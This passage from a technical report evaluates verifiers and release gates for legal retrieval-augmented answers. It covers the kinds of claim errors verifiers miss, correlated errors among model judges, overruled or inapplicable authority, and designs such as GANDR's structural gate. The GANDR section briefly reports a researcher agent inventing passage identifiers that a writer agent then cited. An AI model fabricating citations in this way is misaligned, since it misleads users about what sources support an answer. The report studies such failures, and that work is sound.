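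### The harder kinds of error

Demir and Canbaz altered the supported claims in seven ways. The table shows the average share of claims that the models labeled correctly.

| Error type | What changes | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope contradiction | A condition, such as "admissible if" becoming "admissible regardless of" | 97 |
| Logic reversal | The outcome, such as "affirmed" becoming "reversed" | 96 |
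| Entity swap | A person, judge or statute, replaced by another from the same opinion | 91 |
| Authority swap | The majority's holding, attributed to the dissent, or the reverse | 86 |
| Missing detail | A plausible added fact, such as the length of the sentence | 81 |
| Unaddressed argument | A claim that the court declined to address an argument nobody discussed | 80 |
| Phantom citation | A relevant precedent that the opinion never mentions | 72 |

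The models handled reversals well, so a language model with the full opinion would probably catch "may terminate" where the source has "may not terminate". They had more trouble with an authority swap, because the claim's content is in the document and only the attribution is wrong. A provider could make these errors easier to catch by labeling each passage as majority, concurrence or dissent when it builds the index.

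Phantom citations had the lowest score largely because Llama got only 24% of them right. Without Llama, the average is about 83%, much the same as for unaddressed arguments. A program can catch many phantom citations without a language model by listing the authorities that the opinion names. If a draft cites a case as one the court relied on and the case is not on the list, the claim is ungrounded. No comparable list exists for the arguments a court might have addressed, so checking a claim about them means judging the whole opinion. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 66% of these claims right.

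### When the model fills a gap from memory

Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims that at least six of the seven models got wrong. One described a case as an appeal against a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's short decision upheld a conviction under New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600(2)(a), which covers leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt, but the decision did not describe the offense. Models with this knowledge of the statute labeled the claim "supported", but the correct label under the benchmark's rules is "not found".

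A practicing lawyer would probably not call this a legal error. The description is accurate, and anyone who looks up the section can confirm it. The lawyer might ask for a citation to the statute, and would object more strongly if the draft presented the words as the court's own. Demir and Canbaz did not ask lawyers about such cases and do not report how many there were, so some of the 15.4% may be acceptances a lawyer would let stand.

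A legal verifier should still not rely on the model's memory to pass the claim. If it did, it would also accept an outdated description of a section that the legislature has since amended. It should instead retrieve § 600 and check the claim against both the decision and the statute. The claim is then grounded, as the landlord's 31 March deadline was grounded in the 30-day rule and the date in the question.

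A strict verifier that never takes this extra step will flag many sound statements. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check answers about Canadian case law, and it marked 20% to 29% of the claims as unsupported. The researchers examined 25 flagged claims from each of two setups. About 42% from one setup were valid background or conclusions, and around 60% from the other were sound statements that combined several passages or used very different wording. The rest were real errors, including confusion between "shall not" and "may not". The samples are small, but they suggest that about half of such flags could be false alarms.

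### False alarms in legal conversations

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) tried to reduce these false alarms when checking a chatbot for Indian consumer law. Legal experts held 115 conversations with the chatbot, averaging about seven turns and four hallucinations each. The verifier retrieves twice as many passages as the chatbot used and summarizes the earlier conversation. A language model then lists suspect statements and scores each from 1 to 5 for severity, and the verifier drops those scored below 4 from the list.

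In one conversation, the chatbot gave the address and phone numbers of a consumer commission in the state of Tripura, then offered further help. None of this was in the retrieved documents. The first pass flagged all three. The second pass scored the address 4, the phone numbers 5 and the offer 1, so only the address and phone numbers stayed flagged.

The table compares the precision and recall, in percent, of two versions of HalluDetect and two specialized detectors on the same conversations.

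| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 | 27.91 | 98.35 |
| LettuceDetect | 30.55 | 96.89 |
| HalluDetect with Llama 3.1 | 54.56 | 80.63 |
| HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini | 54.30 | 94.29 |

HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini had nearly twice the precision of the specialized detectors, and its recall was only a few points lower, but almost half of its flags were wrong. For a conversation with four hallucinations, these rates imply roughly three false alarms, compared with about ten for HHEM. The recall figures may be somewhat high because, according to one description in the paper, the people who labeled the conversations used HalluDetect to help find the errors.

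HalluDetect wrongly flagged an email address that the user had supplied earlier in the conversation, so the summary did not always preserve what the verifier needed. It also passed a false street address for an Air India office in Bangalore. Anaokar and colleagues suggest that the verifier sometimes relies on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved text, which also led to models' errors on § 600. A wrong address is easy to catch because a program can search the retrieved passages for it.

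### Verifiers that make the same mistakes

The chatbot in these conversations ran on Llama 3.1. HalluDetect missed about 19% of the hallucinations when it also used Llama 3.1, and about 6% when it used GPT-4o mini. A model may accept an error for the same reason it made it, but GPT-4o mini may also be the better detector. Only a test with chatbots built on both models could separate the two explanations.

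Shared errors are a reasonable concern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, were substantially more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, so choosing two strong models does not guarantee that their errors will be independent.

Demir and Canbaz argue for using several different verifiers. On PARCEL, 290 claims (8.54%) were misjudged by at least three of the seven models, but only eight (0.24%) were misjudged by all seven. At least one model was therefore right about nearly every claim, but it is difficult to know which one.

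A majority vote would not have solved this. At least four models failed on each of 158 claims (4.65%), while Gemini 3 Flash by itself failed on about 3%. If the models' errors had been independent, their published accuracies imply that four or more would have failed together on only about four claims. The models clearly tend to fail on the same claims, though this may be partly because some claims are hard for any reader or some labels are wrong.

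Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this tendency on general entailment questions. The panel had nine models from seven developers, and the correct answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Even its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. On one of the three entailment datasets the panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points, and on the other two it did worse.

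People disagreed on many of Kohli's questions, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible readings. Models from different developers were only slightly less correlated than models from the same one, a smaller difference than *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found. Using another developer's model as the verifier is still sensible, but the provider should not assume that it makes the checks independent. A different type of judge may not make them independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two types of automatic grader.

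Several verifiers catch more faulty claims if any one of them can hold a claim. On PARCEL, with Llama excluded, the six remaining models would together pass at most 27 of the 2,547 faulty claims. That is no more than 1.1%, compared with 3.47% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. They would also flag between 2% and about 5% of the sound claims. That is a good trade on PARCEL, but verifiers as prone to false alarms as those that Zhao and Anaokar tested would flag many more sound claims. Before paying for a second verifier, a provider should run both on the same labeled legal claims and count the faulty ones that both accept.

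A simple program can add a more independent check because it does not share a language model's training. It can compare the numbers, dates and words such as "not", "must" and "unless" in a claim with those in the passage. A mismatch should send the claim to another verifier but not fail it automatically, because "cannot end the tenancy" and "may not terminate the lease" state the same rule.

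## Answers that match their sources and are still wrong in law

A verifier can read every passage correctly and still pass a wrong answer, because the passage may not state the law that governs the question. In spring 2024, Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes the standard and that no court had overturned. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the standard no longer applied under the federal Constitution.

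| | Correct in law | Wrong in law |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage", citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which recognized that right | "The undue burden standard applies to abortion restrictions", citing *Reynolds* |
| **Not grounded** | The same statement about marriage, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | "A lender who receives the collateral has got back part of the loan", citing *Robers v. United States*, which held the opposite |

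Checking an answer against its cited source shows whether the two match, but not whether the answer is correct in law. Judging that takes information that may not be in any retrieved passage, such as the fact that a later court overruled *Casey*.

### The 2024 tests of commercial tools

The examples in the table come from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which found the error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial tools. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and scored the answers by hand. They had publicly registered the questions beforehand, so they could not select the ones that made the tools look bad.

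They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They use "grounded" more strictly than this report does, and call an answer misgrounded if it faithfully reports a case from the wrong jurisdiction. They also judged grounding only for correct answers. Their results therefore don't directly show how many wrong answers matched their sources, but their breakdown of causes gives an idea. The table shows the percentage of each tool's hallucinated answers that each cause contributed to. An answer can have several causes.

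| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Used authority that did not apply | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Reasoned wrongly, often from relevant sources | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Accepted the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A verifier that compares answers with passages could have caught many of Westlaw's errors, since the tool often had the right text but misread it. The verifier would have helped less with Lexis+ AI. Authority that did not apply contributed to wrong answers on roughly 6% to 8% of all questions, depending on the tool.

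These figures are dated. Lexis+ AI's answers changed while the study was running, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to cover older versions. Magesh and colleagues also chose hard questions, so their rates don't estimate the error rate in everyday use.

Later independent evidence is thin. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared four products with lawyers on 200 US research questions, but did not include Lexis or Westlaw. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested both companies, but on a different feature, one that surveys the law of all fifty states. On 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis's 64%. Answering yes to every question would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool answered yes far too often, while Lexis's found only 29% of the provisions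 in the answer key.

The true scores are probably somewhat higher, because the answer key came from an incomplete survey by US Department of Labor attorneys. Some of the researchers had built STARA, a competing tool that scored 83%. Neither test repeats the 2024 questions, so neither shows whether error rates have fallen since. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), this problem is general because evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks.

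### Authority that is no longer law

To catch a repealed statute, a system needs every version of the text and the dates each was in force. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the version that governs is generally the one in force when the relevant events happened, so the newest version is not always the right one.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests models on German law. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but the law changed that August, so a model that applies today's text gets the answer wrong even if it quotes that text exactly.

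The proposed remedy is a program that finds the date in the question and, before the search begins, discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date. On 113 questions that turned on older law, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome 35% of the time from memory, 64% with web search and 81% with one version of the date-filtered search. Every test question contained a date, but real users often leave it out, in which case the tool should ask for it.

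A provision can also expire but remain in the code. STARA reported that Michigan calculates unemployment benefits from weekly wages, citing a section of the current code, but that section covers only benefit years that began before October 2000.

Courts can change the law without changing its text, as *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out in discussing how legal databases record time. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, citing *Byrd v. State*, the case in which the Missouri Supreme Court struck the ban down.

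For case law, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags those that overrule or criticize it. The best known are Shepard's (Lexis) and KeyCite (Westlaw). Searching case law without one is risky. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) rejects searching all case law, partly because about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal.

A language model is not yet a proven substitute for a citator. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) asked four models to classify how one court had treated another's decision, given the paragraphs that discussed it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose an acceptable category for 79.1% of the 239 pairs of decisions, but recognized only 21 of the 30 decisions that a court had overruled, reversed or otherwise invalidated. That model is old, and newer ones may do better. The small entailment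 models that some verifiers use seem to do worse. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) tried using one to find overruled Supreme Court holdings, but abandoned it because its predictions were unusable.

Hiding citations to flagged cases does not correct an answer that relies on them. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. They suspect that the tool wrote the answer first and then left out citations with a red flag. If so, the filter removed the citation that would have warned the reader about the error. A safer design removes or labels bad authority before the model drafts, and holds back any claim left without a citation.

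Some questions still need a lawyer. For example, when a later case overrules an earlier one on only one point, someone has to decide whether the answer relies on that point. The result of a check can also go out of date, so the record should include the date of the check. In April 2024, Ask Practical Law AI wrongly stated that people in the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi) could be barred from buying guns while under a domestic violence restraining order. The Fifth Circuit had held such a ban unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, which made the tool's answer right.

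### The wrong court or the wrong rule

A rule can be current and still not apply. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit, so a verifier given only that passage will pass the answer "yes". But the next subparagraph gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

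They propose that every check record the jurisdiction, the court, the date, the stage of the case and the legal force of the source. They would label a claim "out of scope" when its source does not apply, rather than "contradicted" or "not addressed". They tried the labels on 18 answers they had written themselves, so the trial shows how the labels work but not how often the error occurs.

Simple rules that use these records can catch some legal errors. Westlaw's tool once stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A table of which courts bind which would have been enough to reject that answer. The tool also reported a Ninth Circuit panel's holding that the full court had since overruled. The same table would flag this error if the database linked the two decisions.

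It is harder to check whether the facts fit the rule. The tool has to identify the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency and treat that as relevant, and in less clear cases lawyers will disagree about which facts matter. If the user's own courts have not ruled, a decision from another state may be the best authority available, but the answer has to label it as persuasive, not binding.

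### Contrary authority that nobody retrieved

A verifier can't check an answer against a case it hasn't been given. The drafting model may also fail to detect that a case is missing. Demir found evidence of this using multiple-choice questions about what a court had cited a case for. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made "none of these" the right answer. Six language models, which did little or no reasoning before they answered, picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, did so in 30%, but it also answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions that did contain the right holding.

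To catch these errors, the system can run a second search for each main conclusion. It can look for authority that supports the opposite, read the neighboring provisions for exceptions, and find later cases that cite the same authority. This takes more work than checking the draft, so a provider might reserve it for the claims the answer depends on.

STARA has a model read every provision that passes a keyword filter, not just the top few passages. It found 87% of the provisions in the Department of Labor's survey, which takes a team more than six months, and another 135 that the attorneys had missed. Answering one question across fifty states took about 3.3 hours, which is too slow for a chat tool but may suit an important memo. STARA also missed 69 provisions, some because the filter removed them for their unusual wording and some because the rule was in a regulation rather than a statute.

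If neither federal attorneys nor an exhaustive search found everything, no verifier can certify that contrary authority doesn't exist. It can report the collections it searched, the queries it used and the latest date covered. A lawyer then has to decide whether the search was enough, and whether a case that looks contrary differs on its facts.

### A false premise in the question

When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned *Luther v. Locke*. The decision and its citation are real, so the answer would have passed a check that the case exists, but another judge wrote the opinion.

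The verifier should treat the assumptions in a question as claims to check. Names, dates and votes are easy to look up, but a legal assumption needs its own search because passages retrieved for the original question may not address it. In the 2024 tests, Ask Practical Law AI mostly refused to answer questions with false assumptions, while the other tools often corrected them. Lexis+ AI, for example, noted that Congress had amended the time limit assumed in one question. The high error rates on the expert's false-premise questions described earlier suggest that providers still need this check.

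A doubtful premise is not always false, though. A lawyer may want the best argument for a position that courts have so far rejected, and a tool that "corrects" the question won't help.

### Checking against a graph of Indian cases

*Falkor-IRAC*, which Joy Bose published in May 2026, combines several of these checks. A language model reads Indian judgments and extracts the issues, rules, outcomes and citations. The system stores them as a graph, in which links record that one case cites, overrules or conflicts with another. The verifier then looks up four things:

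- whether each cited case is in the graph
- whether a later case in the graph overrules it
- whether the cited cases conflict with each other and no larger bench has resolved the conflict
- whether each cited statute is still in force

The verdict is valid, invalid, stale (for a repealed statute) or conflict. Invalid and stale drafts go back for revision, while a conflict goes to the user with the answer.

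In Bose's worked example, a person whose bail application failed in the Sessions Court asks whether they can apply again. The draft says they can go to the High Court under section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure if they have fresh grounds, and cites a 2004 Supreme Court case. The verifier finds the case, finds no overruling or repeal, and returns "valid" with a confidence of 1.0.

The verifier in this example has two weaknesses. None of its lookups compares the draft's claim with what the 2004 case held, so a misstatement of the case would have received the same verdict. The graph also marks section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure as not repealed, although India replaced that code on 1 July 2024. The old code still governs some earlier proceedings, but for a new case the verifier would approve a citation to the wrong code.

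Bose ran only ten questions against 51 Supreme Court judgments, using a small model on an ordinary computer. Seven timed out, two ended without a verified answer, and one produced two citations to check, both of which were in the graph. In a separate test of name lookup, the verifier accepted eight real case names and rejected two invented ones. Bose did not measure how well the system detects conflicts and reports no results for overruled cases or repealed statutes.

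Bose makes clear that the verifier checks only against the 51 cases it has ingested. A genuine Supreme Court decision outside that set would get the same "possible hallucination" message as an invented one. More seriously, if the overruling decision is missing, the verifier passes the overruled case as valid. Adding judgments will reduce both errors, but new decisions also need to be added quickly, because they are the most likely to be missing.

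### When the law is unsettled

Lawyers could object that much of the law is contested, so a pass-fail verdict on correctness overstates how certain the law is. Demir and Canbaz's data give this objection some support. Of their 239 pairs, 46 had more than one acceptable label for how a court had treated an earlier case, even after they had left out the most ambiguous ones.

The objection doesn't apply to every claim. No reasonable lawyer thinks *Casey* still binds federal courts, and most filing deadlines have one right answer. Where lawyers disagree, Taranukhin and Shwartz would label the claim "unsettled", give the system credit for reporting the conflict, and penalize it for presenting one side as settled law. An answer may still argue for one side if it labels the argument as such and discloses contrary authority. The verifier can then pass or fail the answer on how it describes the dispute,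 without deciding which side is right.

An answer can also be wrong to call the law unsettled. Lexis+ AI stated that the Eleventh Circuit had not settled what an employee must prove about causation in a claim of retaliation for taking family or medical leave. It cited *Lapham v. Walgreen Co.* for one view and two other decisions for another. But *Lapham* was a recent, controlling Eleventh Circuit decision, and the others were older rulings by lower courts. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described a similar error: an AI tool might report a split among Missouri courts over temporary insanity and cite a case that does not say what the tool claims. A gate that passed every answer labeled "unsettled" would pass both of these.

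An answer should present a split as open only when the decisions address the same legal question, are all still good law, and leave the user's court free to choose. Conflicting decisions from two federal appeals courts meet this test for a user in a third circuit that has not ruled. If the user's circuit has ruled, the answer should lead with that rule and mention the split only where it could matter, for example in an appeal to the Supreme Court. The verifier can check each side against the case cited for it and use the court records to see which decisions are binding. Any claim that no higher court has resolved the question depends on the search, so the answer should give the search date and a lawyer should confirm the claim.

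## The pass-fail gate

The gate is a function $g(v_1,\dots,v_n)$ that takes the verifier's verdicts on a draft's $n$ claims and returns either "release" or "hold". Two providers can run the same verifier on the same draft and make opposite decisions because their gates differ. Any sensible gate would hold the landlord's answer, in which only one of three claims is supported. The choice of gate matters more for a long answer with a single flagged claim.

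### Four rules for the same verdicts

The strictest rule passes an answer only if every claim in it passes. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to 408 general (non-legal) answers. Of the answers that failed, 84.5% contained a fault, and the rule caught 71.8% of all faulty answers. It released the other faulty answers because the verifier had accepted every faulty claim in them. The measured false alarms also depend on who labeled the answers. An earlier set of labels for these answers marked 86 faulty passages, and a second review raised the number to 865, so a flag counted as a false alarm under the earlier labels may have been correct.

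A looser rule requires only a set share of the claims to pass, such as 95%. For an answer with fewer than 20 claims, this is the same as requiring all of them, because one failure in 19 leaves 94.7%. Lower thresholds tolerate a failure but give every claim equal weight. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) show the problem with this in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 general questions at length, then falsify the most important fact in each answer, such as changing "Apache" to "Sioux" in an answer about which tribe Geronimo led. On questions with one right answer, the average share of supported claims fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%.

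One remedy is to count only the material claims. A model labels each claim vital, okay or less important, and the answer fails if any vital claim is unsupported. Under this rule, 89.5% of the falsified answers failed, but so did 45.0% of the unaltered ones, some of which may have contained real errors. The rule separated the two groups less well on open-ended questions, where the average answer had 11 vital claims instead of four. There, 73.8% of the falsified answers and 52.7% of the unaltered ones failed.

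The material-claims rule did not help when GPT-4o deleted the key fact instead of changing it. Such a gate should therefore also require the answer to contain a claim that answers the question. Materiality may be harder to judge in law, where a date in the background facts can decide whether a lawsuit was filed too late.

Under the remaining rule, an answer must pass the checks that a simple program can make, such as whether it has the required parts and whether each citation leads to a retrieved passage. Verdicts on whether the passages support the answer are advisory, so the reader sees them beside the answer but they don't block it.

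A system can also apply its gate to each claim separately. *LabourCrew* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Bangladeshi labor law that drops the claims that fail and releases the rest, if any pass. This keeps the useful parts of an answer, but it is risky if a dropped claim is an exception to one that remains.

*LabourCrew* gives each claim a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the cited provisions are among those retrieved (35%), whether the quoted words appear in them (25%), how the system retrieved the provisions (20%) and the drafting model's own confidence (20%). A claim passes if its score reaches a threshold, which the developers set using labeled claims to keep the expected rate of false acceptances below 10%. The measured rate was 8.1%, compared with 14.7% when a language model made the decision directly. The score does not test whether the quoted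 words support the claim, and the 10% limit is guaranteed only if future claims resemble the labeled ones.

### How errors add up over a whole answer

A verifier that rarely errs on a single claim can still err often on a whole answer. Let $a$ be the share of sound claims that the verifier flags and $m$ the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. If its errors are independent, an every-claim gate releases an answer with $n$ claims, $k$ of them unsupported, with probability

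$$P(\text{release})=(1-a)^{n-k}\,m^{k}$$

On the New York decisions that Demir and Canbaz used, the seven models averaged a false-alarm rate of $a=2.2\%$ and a miss rate of $m=15.4\%$. BM25 with GPT-5 produced answers of about 18 claims on the GDPR. If all 18 claims are sound, the gate releases the answer with probability $0.978^{18}$, or 67%, and blocks it 33% of the time. If one claim is unsupported, the answer passes with probability $0.154\times0.978^{17}$, or about 10.5%. In another 5% of cases, the verifier misses the bad claim and the gate blocks the answer only because of a false alarm elsewhere, so any repair would start with the wrong sentence.

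The table applies the same rates to all four rules. It assumes that every citation is valid, that four of the 18 claims are material and that the system labels them correctly.

| Rule | Sound answers held | Answers with one unsupported claim released |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must pass | 33% | 10.5% |
| 90% of claims must pass | 6% | 73% |
| Every material claim must pass | 9% | 14% if the claim is material, 91% if not |
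| Only format and citations can block | 0% | 100%, with the bad claim flagged in 85% |

The verifier flags the bad claim in most of the faulty answers that the 90% rule releases, but one flag is not enough to hold an answer back.

These numbers are illustrative. Errors in one answer are unlikely to be independent, since one confusing passage can cause several wrong verdicts. If false alarms cluster this way, the every-claim gate would hold back fewer than 33% of sound answers, but each of those would tend to have more false flags.

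The averages also hide large differences between models. Gemini 3 Flash accepted at least 99.5% of the supported claims, so an every-claim gate using it would hold fewer than 9% of sound 18-claim answers. With Llama 3.3 70B, which accepted 89%, the same gate would hold about 88%.

Real drafts may be harder to check than these claims. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' samples, about half of the flags on Canadian legal answers could be false alarms. The proportion was similar in medicine. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compared four setups and found that at most 50.6% of the flagged claims were true hallucinations.

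On the New York decisions, blocking only contradicted claims and giving a warning for those the source doesn't mention would have avoided few false alarms. The models wrongly labeled 2.0% of sound claims "contradicted" and only 0.2% "not found". This gate would still block about 30% of sound 18-claim answers, and it would let through nearly 95% of the unsupported claims.

### A gate that checks only structure

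*GANDR* (Chen Qian and colleagues, September 2026) directly compares a structural gate with a strict support gate on legal questions. Its drafter receives eight retrieved passages and writes an answer in five labeled blocks: conclusion, rule, explanation, application and the conclusion again. The drafter is instructed to end each claim in the explanation and application with the identifier of a retrieved passage.

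A critic then audits the draft. It runs on the same model in a separate session and receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. It splits the explanation and application into claims and labels each one supported, partially supported, unsupported or miscited. The critic also recommends passing or rewriting the draft, but the gate doesn't use this recommendation. The gate releases any draft that has all five blocks in order and text in both conclusions.

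The gate doesn't check that the citations are valid. Qian and colleagues checked them afterward, when they scored the answers, but a working system should check them in the gate.

The test had 185 questions from two existing benchmarks, covering subjects from constitutional law to contracts. All six systems used the same search index and the same small, open model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade-2. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each answer reached the right conclusion. The strict score also required at least one citation, and every citation had to match a retrieved passage. The table shows the scores in percent, including a version of the strict score that doesn't penalize badly formatted citations.

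| System | Right conclusion | Strict score | Strict score, format forgiven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 57.3 | 38.4 | 56.2 |
| Five-block prompt with self-check | 60.0 | 59.5 | 60.0 |
| Improved retrieval | 60.5 | 43.2 | 60.0 |
| Researcher and writer agents | 58.4 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| Draft, review and rewrite in one session | 51.4 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| GANDR | 71.9 | 70.8 | 71.9 |

*GANDR* scored 11.3 points above the best alternative on the strict measure. The two systems differed on 55 questions, and *GANDR* was right on 38 of them, a gap unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.006$). The low strict scores for the plain prompt and improved retrieval were mostly due to formatting. More seriously, the researcher agent invented identifiers and passed them to the writer, which cited them in the correct format.

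The audit can't explain the lead, because the gate released the first draft in 912 of 925 runs (five per question), and the critic had no effect on those answers. The best alternative used almost the same drafting prompt, with six added lines telling the model to check its own work, so the difference probably comes from removing those lines. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may explain part of the gain but did not test its effect separately. The lead shrank with stronger models, to 3.2 points with GPT-5.4 (80.0% against 76.8%).

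No run was rescued by rewriting.

The other 13 runs, each on a different question, used all three permitted rounds without producing the five blocks. *GANDR* then returned the last draft, marked as failed, along with the audit.

### Why a 95% gate made the answers worse

Qian and colleagues also ran the system with its original gate, which passed a draft only if the audit verified 95% of its claims. The strict score fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. Only 3.6% of runs passed on the first draft, and 92.7% still failed after the last permitted round. The scoring counted those last drafts as answers, so the drop measures how much the rewrites damaged the answers. If the system had withheld every failed draft, users would have received an answer in about 7% of runs.

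They conclude that the threshold required more than the verifier could reliably measure. Answers averaged 5.4 claims with GPT-5.4 mini and 8.6 with GPT-5.4. If Nemotron's answers were of similar length, every claim in practice had to pass for an answer to meet the 95% threshold. Only 3.6% of first drafts passed, which implies that the audit flagged between a third and a half of all claims, assuming its verdicts were independent. Some of these flags were surely right, but each false one could send a sound passage back for rewriting.

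Two annotators with legal training checked the audit on 148 claims without seeing its verdicts. On the 131 claims where the two agreed, the audit's flags had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.88. That works out to 19 false alarms among its 96 flags and 11 faulty claims among the 35 it passed.

Recall would probably be lower in use than in this sample. The sample contained equal numbers of all four verdicts, so the audit had flagged about three-quarters of its claims. If the audit flags 40% of claims in ordinary drafts, the same results imply a recall of about 63% and false alarms on about 16% of sound claims. At that rate, a gate that requires every claim to pass would hold back about 70% of seven-claim answers in which every claim is sound. The annotators also worked from the audit's list of claims, so they could not catch anything it had left out.

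The finer labels were much less reliable. The audit's choice among four labels matched the annotators' for only 45.8% of claims, while the annotators matched each other on 88.5%. The audit labelled 35 claims as miscited, and the annotators agreed with that label for 15 of them. Readers can therefore use the audit to find claims to check, but can't rely on it to identify what is wrong with them.

This experiment is good evidence against combining a noisy verifier with a strict threshold and automatic rewriting, but it doesn't show that support checks should never block an answer. A more accurate verifier would have sent fewer sound drafts back for rewriting, and a gate that referred failed drafts to a lawyer would have left their text unchanged.

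### What the structural gate releases

The main objection to *GANDR*'s gate is that it releases answers containing claims that its own audit marked unsupported. Qian and colleagues show this with a question about whether a marketing contract addresses who owns intellectual property arising from the parties' relationship.

The audit lists six claims from the draft and marks four as supported, including that termination requires 60 days' notice and that California law governs disputes. It marks the claim that either party may terminate for material breach as only partially supported, because the cited clause mentions breach without specifying "either party". It marks the remaining claim, that the contract does not address ownership of intellectual property, as unsupported because the claim cites clause 9, which covers revenue sharing. The draft has all five blocks, so the gate releases it.

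The unsupported claim is the only one of the six that answers the question. A gate that counted only material claims would have held back this draft, but one that required 60% of claims to pass would have released it. An advisory flag helps a reader who opens the audit, but someone who reads only the conclusion will miss it.

The flag is also hard to interpret because the claim may be true. The drafter's instructions require a citation after every claim, but no single clause can show that a contract doesn't address a point, so any clause the drafter cited would have looked irrelevant. Rewriting can't fix this because no better citation exists. Qian and colleagues recognize that claims that something is absent need their own treatment.

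*GANDR*'s critic receives only eight passages, which may not be enough to establish that a whole contract does not address a point. Reading the full contract one clause at a time may not be enough either. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a claim about extending a free trial depended on three sentences that never appeared together in the short windows the verifier read. The verifier found no support in any window, then corrected its answer after reading the full text. A contract can likewise split a rule between its definitions and a later clause.

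Even with the full text, models sometimes miss a clause. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ContractEval*, gave 19 models whole commercial contracts and asked them to extract clauses on 41 subjects or answer "no related clause". The rate of wrongly giving that answer was 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 30.6% for one small open model. These models date from mid-2025, and current ones are probably better.

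A low rate of wrongly reporting that a clause is missing isn't enough, because a model can achieve it by always extracting something. Gemma 3 4B never made this error, but it was one of the least accurate models overall. A provider should therefore test a verifier on contracts with and without the clause. When an answer says that a contract doesn't address a point, the gate could require a search of every clause instead of a citation, and the answer should name the documents searched, including any amendments and schedules.

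### Letting a support check block

Zeloni and colleagues offer a way to decide when a verdict on support is reliable enough to hold an answer.

 

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that decides whether a new version of a RAG system may go live. The gate tests versions rather than single live answers, but the same approach would work for both. Each check runs in one of three modes. In "observe" mode a failure only appears in the report, in "review" mode it sends the case to a person, and in "block" mode it stops the release. Some failures, such as a missing source or the wrong version of a document, always block the release.

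A language model that judges whether sources support an answer starts in review mode. Before the model may block answers, the provider has to compare its verdicts with human labels from the same field, preferably on at least 100 examples that include plenty of both sound and faulty answers. The provider must repeat this comparison after any change to the model, its instructions or the threshold.

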